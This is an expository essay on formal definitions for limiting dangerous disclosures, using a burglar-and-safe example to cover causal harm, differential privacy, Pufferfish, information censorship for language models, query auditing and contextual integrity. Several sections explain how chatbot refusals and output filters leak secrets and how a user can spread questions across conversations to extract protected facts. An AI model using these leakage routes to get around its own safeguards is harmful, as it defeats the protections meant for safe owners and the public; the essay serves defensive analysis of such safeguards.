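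The verdict therefore depends on the order of events. If neither site has published the code, the rule forbids both from publishing it. If the first site breaks the rule, the second may then publish the code legitimately. Once it does, the first also complies, because the code is available on the second. The rule then allows both to keep the code up indefinitely.

One could judge the two sites together, as Clarkson and Schneider suggest for systems in general, and compare the present world with one in which neither publishes. This gives the right total of 0.999 but doesn't show which site did wrong. It seems odd to treat the sites alike if one displayed the code prominently and the burglar never opened the other.

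### Did either site harm the owner?

Suppose two sites publish the code to a safe, and a burglar reads it on the first site and steals £10,000. Under a simple counterfactual test, a site harmed the safe's owner only if she would have been better off had that site not published the code. By this test neither site harmed her, even though the burglar used a code that both had published. Without the first site, he would have got the code from the second, and removing the second would have changed nothing because he never used it.

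Beckers, Chockler and Halpern discuss this kind of case in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. In an example they borrow, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so under the counterfactual test the heart attack did him no harm. They reject this conclusion and replace the test with a more careful account of causes.

In their account, an event causes an outcome if changing the event would change the outcome while certain other facts stay as they actually were. For the two sites, let A and B be 1 if the first and second site publish the code. Let F be 1 if the burglar gets the code from the first site, S if he gets it from the second, and R if he robs the safe. If he always tries the first site first, then

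F = A

S = B ∧ ¬F

R = F ∨ S

where ∨ means "or". In the actual case A, B, F and R are 1 and S is 0. If A changes to 0 and everything else follows the equations, F becomes 0, S becomes 1 and the robbery still happens. That is the counterfactual test. But the burglar did not in fact get the code from the second site, so the definition allows S to stay at 0. With A and S both at 0, there is no robbery, and the first site's publication is therefore a cause of it. The same method clears the second site. If B changes to 0, F is still 1 and the burglar still robs the safe, whichever other facts stay fixed.

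To harm someone, an action must cause an outcome that is worse for her than the alternative it replaced, and also worse than a default, the level of wellbeing that the analyst takes as normal for her. If the default is that nobody robs the owner, only the first site has harmed her.

The verdict changes if the burglar reads both pages and gets the code from both at once. The robbery then happens if either site publishes the code (R = A ∨ B), so changing one site alone would not prevent it, whatever else one holds fixed. Neither publication is a cause by itself, but the pair is, because removing both would have prevented the robbery. Each publication is therefore "part of a cause", and the two together harmed the owner.

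Applying the counterfactual test to the pair also gives this answer, but it makes too many pairs count as harmful. Suppose only one site published the code, and another published a weather forecast. Removing both would have prevented the robbery, so by this test the pair harmed the owner. The causal definition excludes the forecast because it requires a cause to have no unnecessary parts.

Richens, Beard and Thompson, who proposed a rival account, argue in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that the causal definition is too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. The two sites show why someone might think so. Holding S at 0 means imagining a burglar who finds nothing on the first site and then doesn't look at the second, but this burglar would have looked. If the first site had disclosed nothing, the owner would have lost just as much.

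The two tests seem to suit different questions. A court that wants to know who contributed to the robbery has good reason to prefer the causal test. A developer who wants to know whether removing one page would prevent robberies needs the counterfactual test, and should accept the answer if it is no. It becomes a problem when every supplier treats that answer as permission to publish.

The causal definition can't directly replace the rule, because it applies to a complete description of what happened, including which site the burglar opened. When a developer decides whether to release something, those events haven't happened yet, so she would have to estimate how likely each course of events is.

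It also has its own baseline, the default. The first site's operators could argue that public codes are now normal, so an owner who uses this one should expect a robbery. On that argument, the outcome is no worse than the default and the site has harmed nobody. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern accept that reasonable people disagree about defaults. Their example is a waiter who receives no tip, which harms him if tips are normal in his country and only fails to benefit him if they aren't. For the two sites, the disagreement about the default is the same as the original disagreement about what burglars could get anyway.

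### A baseline that rises with each release

AI developers face a version of this disagreement in which the baseline moves. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 0.05 to a burglar's chance of opening a safe, compared with the models already available. If his chance starts at 0.01, twenty compliant releases can make his success certain. If the baseline were fixed at 0.01, the second release to add the full 0.05 would break the rule.

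This is a good reason to tie a threshold to a year, as OpenAI does with 2021. A fixed baseline prevents small steps from adding up unnoticed, and stops a company from citing its own last model as proof that the next one adds little. But over time the baseline becomes a worse description of what people can already get elsewhere. If a rival's freely available model gives the same help, a developer who withholds hers has met a stricter standard without making the owner of the safe any better off.

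The baseline of what people can find without language models becomes harder to measure over time, because researchers cannot give participants the internet of 2021. Hong and colleagues had to block language models on the network and on each device, including the AI summaries in search engines, and four people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools. That group also had access to the web pages of 2025, some of which language models may have helped to write.

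Developers have left themselves room to respond to rivals. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, describes a clause letting the company change its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The capability threshold can then stay tied to 2021 while the safeguards depend on the current market. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In its earlier policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

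Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give a parallel example. A self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more seriously. By their definition, the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", since the alternative was worse. The manufacturer can use this to justify the decision. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and he would then have avoided both collisions. The manufacturer's argument works only if the model of the situation leaves out this third option. Anyone assessing a developer's claim that a rival would do worse should likewise ask which options it omits, such as releasing the model without the hazardous capability.

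Another option is to make restraint conditional. Anthropic has committed to following its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Similarly, each of the two websites could promise to keep the code offline as long as the other does. This keeps the code secret if nobody has published it yet and each site can check on the other. If both have already published it, they have to remove it together, and even that doesn't stop a burglar who has already copied it.

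## Limits on what a recipient can infer

A developer could consider only what her own system teaches burglars, not what they could have learned elsewhere. The rule would be that a conversation must leave the recipient's beliefs about the secret unchanged. This is weaker than zero knowledge, which lets an exchange convey only one agreed statement, because here the recipient may learn anything about other subjects.

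Statisticians had the same ambition for censuses and surveys. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) writes this aim as

Pr[P(i) | M(D)] ≈ Pr[P(i)]

where P(i) is any claim about the individual i, D is the database and M(D) is what its keepers release. For the safe, the burglar's probability for each possible code should be about the same after a conversation as before it.

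*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) shows that no useful release can guarantee that a recipient will learn nothing about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Suppose that the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a secret, and that a database gives women's average height by nationality. Someone who knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her exact height. This is possible even though the averages look harmless and the people who published them may never have heard of her.

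### A proof with one bit

The idea behind the general result fits into a few lines. Let s be the secret, a bit that is 1 if the last digit of the safe's code is odd and 0 if it is even. Let w be the answer to a harmless question, 1 if the home side won last night and 0 if it didn't. Assume that the burglar thinks both results equally likely and that the match has nothing to do with the safe. An accomplice who knows both bits gives him the hint

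z = s ⊕ w

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

The hint alone tells him nothing. Whatever s is, exactly one result of the match would produce the hint he holds, and that result had a probability of 1/2. The hint was therefore equally likely with an odd digit and with an even one, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change his beliefs about s. Then he asks a chatbot who won. Once he has w, he calculates

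z ⊕ w = s ⊕ w ⊕ w = s

because any bit combined with itself gives 0. With the code at 317 and a home win, for example, the hint is 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, and the result turns it into 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, so the digit is odd.

The hint and the chatbot's answer work like two shares in Shamir's secret sharing, but the chatbot's developer never split a secret. The accomplice made the hint to fit an answer the chatbot would have given anyway, and any other answer the burglar couldn't predict would have worked.

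Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". The proof fails only to the extent that the answer is predictable. If the home side wins 90% of its matches, and odd and even digits are equally likely, the burglar can guess s from the hint with a 90% chance of being right, and the chatbot's answer raises that chance by only 10 percentage points. If the result is certain in advance, the chatbot adds nothing, but then nobody has a reason to ask it.

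Their theorem replaces the match result with a list of answers that users can learn from the release. Real answers are seldom as unpredictable as a fair coin flip, so they measure the list by its min-entropy, which is the chance of guessing the entire list in one try, expressed in bits. A chance of 1 in 1,024 is ten bits. A randomness extractor condenses the list into a shorter string of almost perfectly random bits, and the accomplice combines the secret with that string. For a secret of ℓ bits, the list needs a min-entropy of 3ℓ plus some slack. A three-digit code fits into ten bits, so 50 unpredictable yes-or-no answers are ample. Adding the answers to the hint raises the burglar's chance of getting the code by at least 0.997.

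Adding random errors to the answers doesn't help if most answers stay correct. A related tool, the fuzzy extractor, lets two people derive the same random string from lists that differ in a few places.

Dwork and Naor concede that this adversary is "arguably contrived", since an accomplice who knows the code and wants to help would just tell it to the burglar. But no accomplice is needed for the remark about Terry Gross, or for a burglar to know that the owner took her code from her bus. The theorem shows that a developer can't promise that no recipient will learn anything about the secret from her system, whatever they already know, unless its answers are useless. Any guarantee therefore has to specify which recipients it covers. The theorem doesn't show that many readers hold such hints.

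Cryptographers do achieve something close to Dalenius's aim. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message learns practically nothing about the text that he couldn't have learned without it. The message is still useful to the intended reader, who has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Dwork and Naor point out that a database has no such key, because the user and the adversary are the same person. The same is true of a chatbot that answers everyone.

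### Bounding one person's contribution

Deleting Terry Gross's record would not protect her height, since the database may never have contained it. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, therefore gave up the absolute promise for a relative one, which she worked out with Frank McSherry in 2006. Any given output should be about as likely whether or not a particular person's data are in the database:

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

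Here K is the randomized program that produces the output, D₁ and D₂ are any two databases that differ by one person's record, S is any set of outputs, and ε is a small number that the database's keeper chooses.

Suppose a survey asks 10,000 owners of safes whether their code is their house number, and 4,000 say yes. One owner can change this count by at most 1. Before publishing the count, the keeper of the data adds a random error with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the error averages 10 and is below 30 about 19 times out of 20. One owner's participation then makes any given published figure at most about 10.5% more likely, so owners have little reason to lie or decline to take part.

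A burglar who reads that about 4,000 owners in 10,000 use their house number still learns enough to open roughly two safes in five on the first try, including those of owners who refused to take part. The definition permits this because no single owner's reply made much difference. Dwork and Naor intended this, writing that they "specifically aim to disclose aggregate information about large groups". The protection they prove weakens accordingly, from a factor of e^ε for one person to e^(εc) for a group of c people. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 for ten people and about 22,000 for a hundred.

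*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) explains how two definitions that sound alike can differ so much. Dalenius compared having the database with not having it, while differential privacy compares a database containing Alice's record with one where another record replaces it. Differential privacy therefore limits the effect of one person's data on the output. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) stresses that Dwork explicitly rejected the view that her definition limits what people can infer.

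The definition allows an output to reveal general facts, and many information hazards are general facts. The alloy in the safe's bolt melts at 70 °C regardless of who takes part in a survey, and a factory that ships every safe with the code 000 does so whether or not a given customer complains. A developer could apply the definition to a language model by treating each training document as one person's record. Protection would then depend on how many documents contain a fact, which has little to do with how dangerous the fact is. The definition would protect a code that appears in a single e-mail, but it would also suppress a harmless fact that appears in only one document, and it would do little to hide a hazardous fact that appears in a hundred.

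### Naming the secrets and the beliefs

Researchers who wanted to protect particular facts went back to beliefs, but limited the recipients. In the framework called Pufferfish, which *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) describes, whoever writes the rule has to supply three things. One is a set of secrets. Another is a set of pairs of secrets that the recipient must not be able to tell apart, such as "the code is 317" and "the code is 318". The last is a class Θ of probability distributions, each of which represents what some adversary might believe. For every pair (s₁, s₂), every belief θ in the class and every output, the rule requires

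Pr[output | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output | s₂, θ]

and the same with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. By Bayes' rule, an output can then change a recipient's odds between the two secrets by at most a factor of e^ε.

Suppose a directory service tells a burglar that the owner's phone number ends in 317. One burglar thinks her phone number is unrelated to her code, so for him the output was equally likely with either code and the factor is 1. Another thinks there is an even chance that she used the last three digits of her number, and that otherwise she chose at random. For him the output had a probability of 0.5005 if the code is 317 and 0.0005 if it is 318, so his odds change by a factor of 1,001. If the rule allows a factor of 2, the service may give out the number when Θ contains only the first burglar but must withhold it when Θ contains the second.

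Differential privacy is equivalent to one particular choice of secrets and beliefs, as *Verifying Pufferfish Privacy in Hidden Markov Models* (2020) notes. Other choices protect information that differential privacy does not. Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, mention a version in which the secret is a property of the whole dataset. The keeper of the safe survey could list as a secret the share of owners who use their house number, and would then have to add enough noise to hide it. General facts can therefore be secrets, as long as somebody lists them and specifies what recipients already believe about them.

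Outputs that each pass the test can still fail it together, as with Shamir's shares. Neither the hint z nor the match result alone changes the odds on the secret bit, but together they reveal it. Researchers are still working on such repeated releases, the subject of *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026).

### Information censorship

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, adapted these ideas to language models. They start from a question that a malicious user wants to answer and a set of answers that he must not come to believe. If p₀ is the probability he gives to such an answer before talking to the system, and p₁ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

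p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀)

in bits. The logarithm on its own would be the same for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Glukhov and colleagues consider the second far more serious, so they multiply by the final probability. The table applies their formula to two burglars who hear "the last digit is 7", and to one who knows nothing and hears "the code is 317 or 318".

| Recipient | Before | After | Leakage | Added chance of opening the safe |
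|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, hears the last digit | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.033 bits | 0.009 |
| Knows the first two digits, hears the last | 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 bits | 0.9 |
| Knows nothing, hears "317 or 318" | 0.001 | 0.5 | 4.5 bits | 0.499 |

For the last digit, the formula gives the informed burglar a hundred times the leakage of the ignorant one, which matches the difference in their added chances. A plain count of bits could not capture this difference. But the formula doesn't measure harm in general, as the bottom row shows. A limit of four bits would allow the disclosure that makes a robbery certain and block one that adds little more than half as much to the burglar's chance.

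A system satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship if its expected leakage over k exchanges is at most ε bits for every recipient in a stated class and every set of k questions. Only forbidden conclusions count toward leakage, so a burglar can become certain of a permitted answer to his question, which changes his beliefs a great deal, without the system violating the definition.

Glukhov and colleagues give one method that meets the definition for single exchanges. The system returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty one. They set t to 1 or to ε divided by the largest leakage that any question could cause for any recipient in the class, whichever is smaller.

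Suppose the last digit is the most revealing thing the system could say, and the limit is 0.1 bits. If the class contains only burglars who know nothing, the largest leakage is 0.033 bits, so the system always answers. If the class includes burglars who know the first two digits, the largest leakage is 3.3 bits, and t, the fraction of questions the system answers, falls to 0.03. The system ignores the other 97 in every 100 questions to which the developer applies the method. If she applies it to every question, that includes questions about opening hours. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if the empty replies are worthless to honest users, those users keep exactly the fraction t of the value they had before.

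A limit on the average also allows harm in individual cases. The informed burglar usually gets an empty reply, but three times in a hundred he gets the digit and opens the safe.

### The bound over many exchanges

Someone can spread his questions over separate conversations, so Glukhov and colleagues also ask what a system guarantees over k exchanges if it keeps each one within ε without looking at the others. Writing y₁, y₂ and so on for the exchanges, their bound is

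total leakage ≤ kε + Σ I(yⱼ ; y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁ | secret)

with the sum running from j = 2 to k. Each term in it measures how much the earlier exchanges would tell someone about exchange j even if he already knew the secret.

The hint and the match result show why the sum is necessary. Each alone leaks nothing about the secret bit, so ε can be zero. But for someone who knows the bit, the hint determines the result and so gives one bit of information about it. The bound is therefore 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is what the hint and result together reveal. To use the bound, a developer has to know how all the system's possible answers depend on one another. Glukhov and colleagues note that the sum is zero if every answer is a fixed function of a single true value that the system knows.

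The digits of the code are such functions. Learning all three raises the ignorant burglar's probability for the correct code, 317, from 0.001 to 1, a leakage of about 10 bits. But each digit alone leaks 0.033 bits, so the bound for all three seems to be 0.1 bits. The mistake is that the proof averages over the replies the system would give for every code the burglar considers possible, so the bound applies to his expected leakage before he asks. He gives 317 a probability of 1 in 1,000, so his expected leakage about 317 from all three digits is a thousandth of 10 bits, or 0.01. Calculated in the same way, one digit leaks 0.0033 bits in expectation, and three times that is 0.01.

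On this reading, the theorem holds, but it bounds an average over safes, most of which have other codes. The owner of this safe wants to know what happens when the code is 317. Her developer can get a more relevant figure by including burglars who already know two digits in the class. For the system to reveal a digit reliably, the limit for a single exchange must then be at least 3.3 bits. Three times that is the 10 bits the burglar actually gains. Keeping the total small would require the system to withhold almost everything.

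Glukhov and colleagues prove a further limit on every method of this kind. What an honest user can learn about his own question is at most the sum of three quantities: ε, the uncertainty that would remain about his question if he knew the forbidden answer, and whatever he learns from the exchange about permitted answers to the forbidden question. If the developer has listed several forbidden questions, the limit is the smallest of their sums.

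An owner who has forgotten the last digit of her own code knows as much as the informed burglar. If every possible code counts as a forbidden answer, a system that lets him learn at most 0.1 bits about the code also limits her to 0.1 of the 3.3 bits she needs. This limit hardly affects someone who wants to know when the shop opens, because the code reveals nothing about the opening time. But a longer list of forbidden questions is more likely to include one closely related to what an honest user wants to know. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a badly designed system could also withhold the opening time.

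Nobody can find a general chatbot's largest leakage by trying every question with every recipient. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) contrasts finding a leak with certifying a bound on leakage, partly through experiments on language models that have fictitious 16-character secrets planted in them and are trained to refuse to reveal them. The test counts a leak only if the complete secret appears in the output, so a model that revealed 15 of the 16 characters would pass, even though anyone could guess the last one in a few tries.

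### A database small enough to check

Limits on inference are easier to prove for a database than for a chatbot. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) describes controlled query evaluation, in which a policy lists the sensitive information and a program called a censor examines every question. If the true answer could compromise the policy, the censor distorts the answer, for example by refusing or lying. An optimal censor gives as many answers as the policy allows.

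The safe can be treated as a database with a single entry. Assume everyone knows that the owner has changed the factory code, 000, so a visitor starts out believing that the other 999 codes are equally likely. The policy is that no visitor may become certain of any digit. Visitors may ask questions from a fixed list, and the censor records the replies. A verifier can go through every code and every sequence of questions, list the codes still consistent with the replies, and check that they never all agree on a digit. This is the same kind of proof as the one for the lift, and it is possible because the codes, the questions, the secrets and the visitor's starting beliefs are all written down.

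Real databases are too large for such a list, but better methods exist for some of them. Many come with an ontology, a set of general rules from which a program can derive further facts. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) reports that the computation a censor needs grows at a manageable rate with the size of the database, provided the ontology uses one simple rule language designed for large amounts of data and the policies forbid certain combinations of facts. It also considers a strong test of confidentiality, which a system passes only if some database without secrets would produce the same answers.

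The policy in the example allows replies that make a digit much easier to guess. Suppose the visitor asks for the largest digit in the code and the censor truthfully replies "7". The reply complies because it makes no digit certain. But 169 codes have 7 as their largest digit, and 64 of them end in 7, so the probability that the last digit is 7 has risen from 0.1 to 0.38. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* criticises earlier systems that protect only against exact reconstruction of the sensitive data. It proposes "full deniability", under which a user learns nothing about the sensitive data, so the censor would have had to refuse the first question.

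### A refusal that gives the secret away

Suppose the visitor has heard that the largest digit is 7 and now asks for the larger of the first two digits. The code is 317, so the true answer is 3. The censor refuses to give this answer because it would prove that the last digit is 7.

The visitor can work out why the censor refused. If either of the first two digits had been 7, the true answer would have been "7". That answer would have left every digit uncertain, so the censor would have given it. The censor refuses only when both of the first two digits are below 7, so the last digit must be 7. The censor has checked every answer and never given one that breaks the policy, but the visitor now knows the digit the policy protects.

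Xiong, in *Statistical Databases Query Auditing*, distinguishes offline auditing, in which a program checks a finished list of answers for a breach, from online auditing, in which it decides whether to answer each question as it arrives. Using a method that examines only the answers is dangerous in online auditing. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* likewise notes that refusals release information and can disclose data.

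Refusing some harmless questions at random reduces what a refusal reveals but doesn't eliminate it. If the censor also refused a fifth of the questions it could safely answer, a refusal here would still raise the probability that the last digit is 7 from 0.38 to 0.71.

Simulatable auditing fixes this. The censor uses only the questions and its earlier replies, not the code, to decide whether to refuse. It considers every code consistent with those replies and refuses if the true answer would break the policy for any of them. The first question is safe for all 999 codes, so the censor answers "7". The second would give away the last digit for some codes, such as 317, so the censor refuses whatever the code is, even if it is 713 and the true answer would be harmless. The visitor could have run the same calculation and predicted the refusal, so he learns nothing from it. The simulator in a zero-knowledge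 proof likewise produces replies without access to the secret.

| Reply to the second question | Codes still possible | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer, "3" | 7 | Certain |
| A refusal that depends on the code | 49 | Certain |
| A simulatable refusal | 169 | Uncertain |

The price is that the censor refuses in 120 of the 169 possible cases in which the true answer would have been safe.

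A censor could also lie and say "7", as it truthfully would for the code 713. If the visitor knows that it lies in such cases, he is left with the same 169 codes as after a simulatable refusal. If he doesn't know, he believes something false about the code, which does no harm if he is a burglar. But the censor must then keep its later answers consistent with the lie. If the visitor asked whether the first digit is 7 and then whether the second is, two truthful replies would expose the lie. A chatbot that lied about the melting point of an alloy could also injure an engineer who had an honest reason to ask.

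### Listing the forbidden conclusions

A developer who writes a rule about inference instead of a list of forbidden sentences doesn't have to foresee every route to the conclusion, as long as her model of the recipient contains them. The single rule "the visitor must not learn the code" covers the number itself, the owner's bus and phone number, and the hint with the match result.

She does have to foresee the conclusion. The entry protects the code but not the money, so a system can comply with it and still tell a burglar that the bolt melts at 70 °C or that the back panel is loose. She can add these weaknesses to the list, but she can't add one that nobody has discovered yet. If the system can discover such weaknesses itself, the list may therefore omit the most dangerous conclusions.

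For text in ordinary language, someone also has to decide which answers express a forbidden conclusion. Glukhov and colleagues define the forbidden answers as a set of strings. This set is easy to describe for the safe, but for a question such as "how would someone get past this lock?" it contains every adequate explanation, in every wording, and nothing else. Deciding which explanations are adequate takes knowledge of locks and of the people who might try to open them, so someone must make much of the difficult judgement before the formal definition can be applied.

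### Choosing the recipients to cover

The class of assumed recipients matters as much as the list. In the example with a limit of 0.1 bits, adding one type of burglar to the class cut the share of questions that the system answered from 100% to 3%. If the class had left him out, the proof would still have been correct for everyone else, but he would have opened the safe.

If the developer wants a guarantee that covers every conceivable recipient, it must cover people with hints like z. For any useful answer, some possible hint turns it into a disclosure, so Dwork and Naor's theorem applies and her system can output almost nothing. To get a useful guarantee, she has to exclude some conceivable recipients on the grounds that they don't exist or are too rare to matter. These are claims about people, and a proof about her system can't supply the evidence she needs for them.

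Her task is still easier than estimating an average over recipients. She needs to know only whether to allow for burglars who already have the first two digits, not how many of them there are. But the answer can change overnight, for instance if a newspaper prints those digits.

### Refusals from a chatbot

The method with random empty replies depends on the assumption that a safe reply leaks nothing. This is reasonable if the system chooses when to send an empty reply purely at random, with the same odds for every question. In practice, a developer would want her chatbot to send empty replies only on dangerous subjects, and an empty reply would then be a sign that the user had asked about one.

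A refusal can also reveal the fact itself. Suppose a burglar asks whether the code is 315, then 316, then 317. A chatbot that says "no" to the wrong numbers and refuses to comment on the right one has effectively confirmed it. A filter that reads the draft answer and blocks it when it is hazardous can leak the code this way, because its decision depends on the answer. A filter that sees only the question, and has no access to the code, would treat all three questions alike. This is one reason to judge requests, although Yuan and colleagues had other good reasons to move away from that approach. The drawback, as in simulatable auditing, is that the filter also has to refuse questions with harmless answers.

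A visitor learns nothing from a simulatable refusal because he could have predicted it, but to predict it he must already know the policy. Making the policy public does no harm in the case of the safe, because everyone assumes that a shop keeps its code secret. For an obscure hazard, a public entry on the list would point people towards something they might never have thought of. If the developer keeps the list secret, the first refusal reveals the entry to whoever asked. She can instead publish a broad heading, such as "locks and safes", and refuse everything under it. This conceals which fact is dangerous, but she must also refuse the owner who wants to know why her safe keeps jamming.

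## Rules that depend on who the recipient is

A system that could identify who was asking could tell the owner of a safe why it keeps jamming and refuse to tell a burglar. Hospitals, banks and governments have long used rules that give information to one person and withhold it from another. Computer scientists have written some of these rules in temporal logic, which can also express the rule for the lift.

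### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thinks privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting, an account she calls contextual integrity. Earlier writers had mostly described privacy as secrecy, or as control over information about oneself. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum explains that a privacy norm refers to a sender, a recipient, a subject (the person the information is about), a type of information and a transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass.

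When a patient tells her doctor about an illness, she is both the sender and the subject, and the transmission principle is confidentiality, so the doctor may not pass the news on. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) uses this example and then replaces the doctor with a friend. Even if the patient uses the same words, the principle may now be reciprocity, because friends expect to hear about each other's problems.

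Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned parts of the theory into temporal logic, with Nissenbaum as one of the four authors. Lecture slides by Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, summarise their model. The state of the system records who knows what about whom, and each message adds to it:

k′ = k ∪ ({recipient} × content)

Here k is everything that everyone knew before the message, and k′ is what they know afterwards. The new part of k′ pairs the recipient with each fact in the message. Norms in this logic can allow or forbid a transfer, and they can refer to past and future actions, such as consent a patient gave last year. Barth and colleagues report that the logic captures many of the ideas of privacy in three American laws, which cover health records, children's use of the internet, and banking.

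### Checking a log of messages

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, give a rule based on the health privacy law, HIPAA. An organisation may send someone a patient's health information only if he is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. In symbols, for all values of the letters,

send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ purp(m, u) ∧ tagged(m, q, t) ∧ attr_in(t, phi)

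⇒ (inrole(p₂, doc(q)) ∧ purp_in(u, treatment)) ∨ once consents(q, sendaction(p₁, p₂, (q, t)))

The first line defines the messages to which the rule applies. Sender p₁ sends recipient p₂ a message m, labeled with its purpose u and tagged as carrying information of type t about patient q. Type t must count as protected health information, or phi. Under the second line, either p₂ must be q's doctor and u must be a kind of treatment, or q must have previously consented to p₁ giving p₂ information of type t.

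Suppose a hospital's register lists Dr Bell as Ana's doctor, and its log has five entries.

| Day | Log entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana consents to the hospital sending her prescriptions to her insurer | Nothing to check |
| 2 | The hospital sends the insurer her prescriptions, labelled "billing" | Complies |
| 3 | The hospital sends the insurer her test results, labelled "billing" | Violation |
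| 4 | The hospital sends Dr Bell her test results, labelled "surgery" | Undecided |
| 5 | The hospital sends her employer a message without tags | Complies |

The message on day 3 breaks the rule because Ana's consent covered only her prescriptions, and the insurer is not her doctor. On day 4 the recipient has the right role, but Garg and colleagues assume that a program can't work out which purposes count as treatment. Their program therefore returns the part it can't settle, purp_in(surgery, treatment), for a person to decide. They prove that the program always finishes, and that any later version of the log satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies what the program returned.

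The message on day 5 could contain Ana's whole medical history and still comply, because the rule applies only to tagged messages and a tag may not match the text. A hospital can train its clerks to fill in the tags, and audit them. A chatbot's developer would need a program that reads each answer and tags it correctly, which is much the same problem as labelling answers "hazardous".

Real laws leave many decisions to people. HIPAA lets a hospital give the police information about a patient who has died if it believes the death was suspicious, and no program can look up what a hospital believes. Of the law's 84 clauses about sending information, Garg and colleagues estimate that their program could settle every condition in 17 and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Researchers have had more success writing the rules formally than automating them. *Report on the NSF Workshop on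 Formal Methods for Security* (2016) credits a related project with the first complete formal version of every disclosure clause in HIPAA and in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial institutions.

A check of this kind can never find a violation of some rules. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe a Gramm-Leach-Bliley rule that requires a bank to notify customers either before or after it shares their data with an outside company. A bank that has not yet notified them can still do so later, so no finite log can prove a violation. A deadline fixes this, as in another of Garg and colleagues' examples, which requires an organisation to answer a request within 30 days.

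### From intentions to credentials

*Context Reasoner* (2025) extends contextual integrity from privacy to safety in language models by treating both as flows of information. The extension loses the role of consent, because a fact such as an alloy's melting point isn't about a person who could agree to its disclosure. The norms are also less settled for safety than for privacy. In *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), each context exists for a purpose, such as treating people in a hospital. A general chatbot has no single purpose, so its developer has to decide who should receive what.

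Suppose the safe's manufacturer runs a chatbot that can explain how to open a jammed safe. The rule it would like to enforce is

G(explained(x) ⇒ honest(x))

where x is the person asking. Nobody can observe honesty, so the manufacturer uses a locksmith's licence instead:

G(explained(x) ⇒ licensed(x))

A program can check this rule against a public register. The licence is a proxy, and how well it works depends on who holds a licence. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the explanation, 100 of them are burglars, and the burglars who get it cause an average loss of £9,000 each.

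| Group | Honest people | Burglars | Expected loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,900 | 100 | £90 |
| Licensed | 900 | 1 | £10 |
| Unlicensed | 9,000 | 99 | £98 |

With a threshold of £20 per answer, the manufacturer can serve the licensed group but not the public. The licence is useful because an honest person in this example is about nine times as likely as a burglar to have one. If burglars could get licences as easily as honest people, a licence would not help the manufacturer distinguish them. Even with a fairly good credential, about 99 in every 100 people the manufacturer turns away are honest.

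Many credentials certify skill, and skill makes a dishonest person more dangerous. The table ignores this by assuming that a burglar with a licence does no more damage than one without. Suppose 1 in 1,000 locksmiths would rob a safe, compared with 1 in 100 laymen, and the explanation raises a locksmith's chance of success by 0.9 but a layman's by only 0.05. The expected increase in successful robberies is then 0.0009 per locksmith and 0.0005 per layman, so the manufacturer would do better to refuse the locksmiths. A credential that shows who will answer for any misuse may be more useful than one that shows expertise.

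Another approach is to define the purpose of a request more precisely and audit it afterwards. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor could then check whether opening a celebrity's medical file makes sense as part of a plan to treat her. This should catch a clerk who opened the file out of curiosity. It helps less against a burglar posing as a locksmith, because he behaves exactly as a locksmith would until he has the explanation.

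### DNA customers and deemed exports

Companies that make DNA to order have combined a rule about content with a rule about the customer. Under the 2024 White House framework, if screening flagged a sequence of concern, the provider was also supposed to check that the customer was legitimate. Most orders contain no such sequence, so most customers never face this check. Customers' institutions also have duties. The University of Hawaii's *Biological Safety Program* announced that its biosafety staff and committee would apply a policy based on the framework from 1 October 2024, and that it would post a list of approved vendors if one became available.

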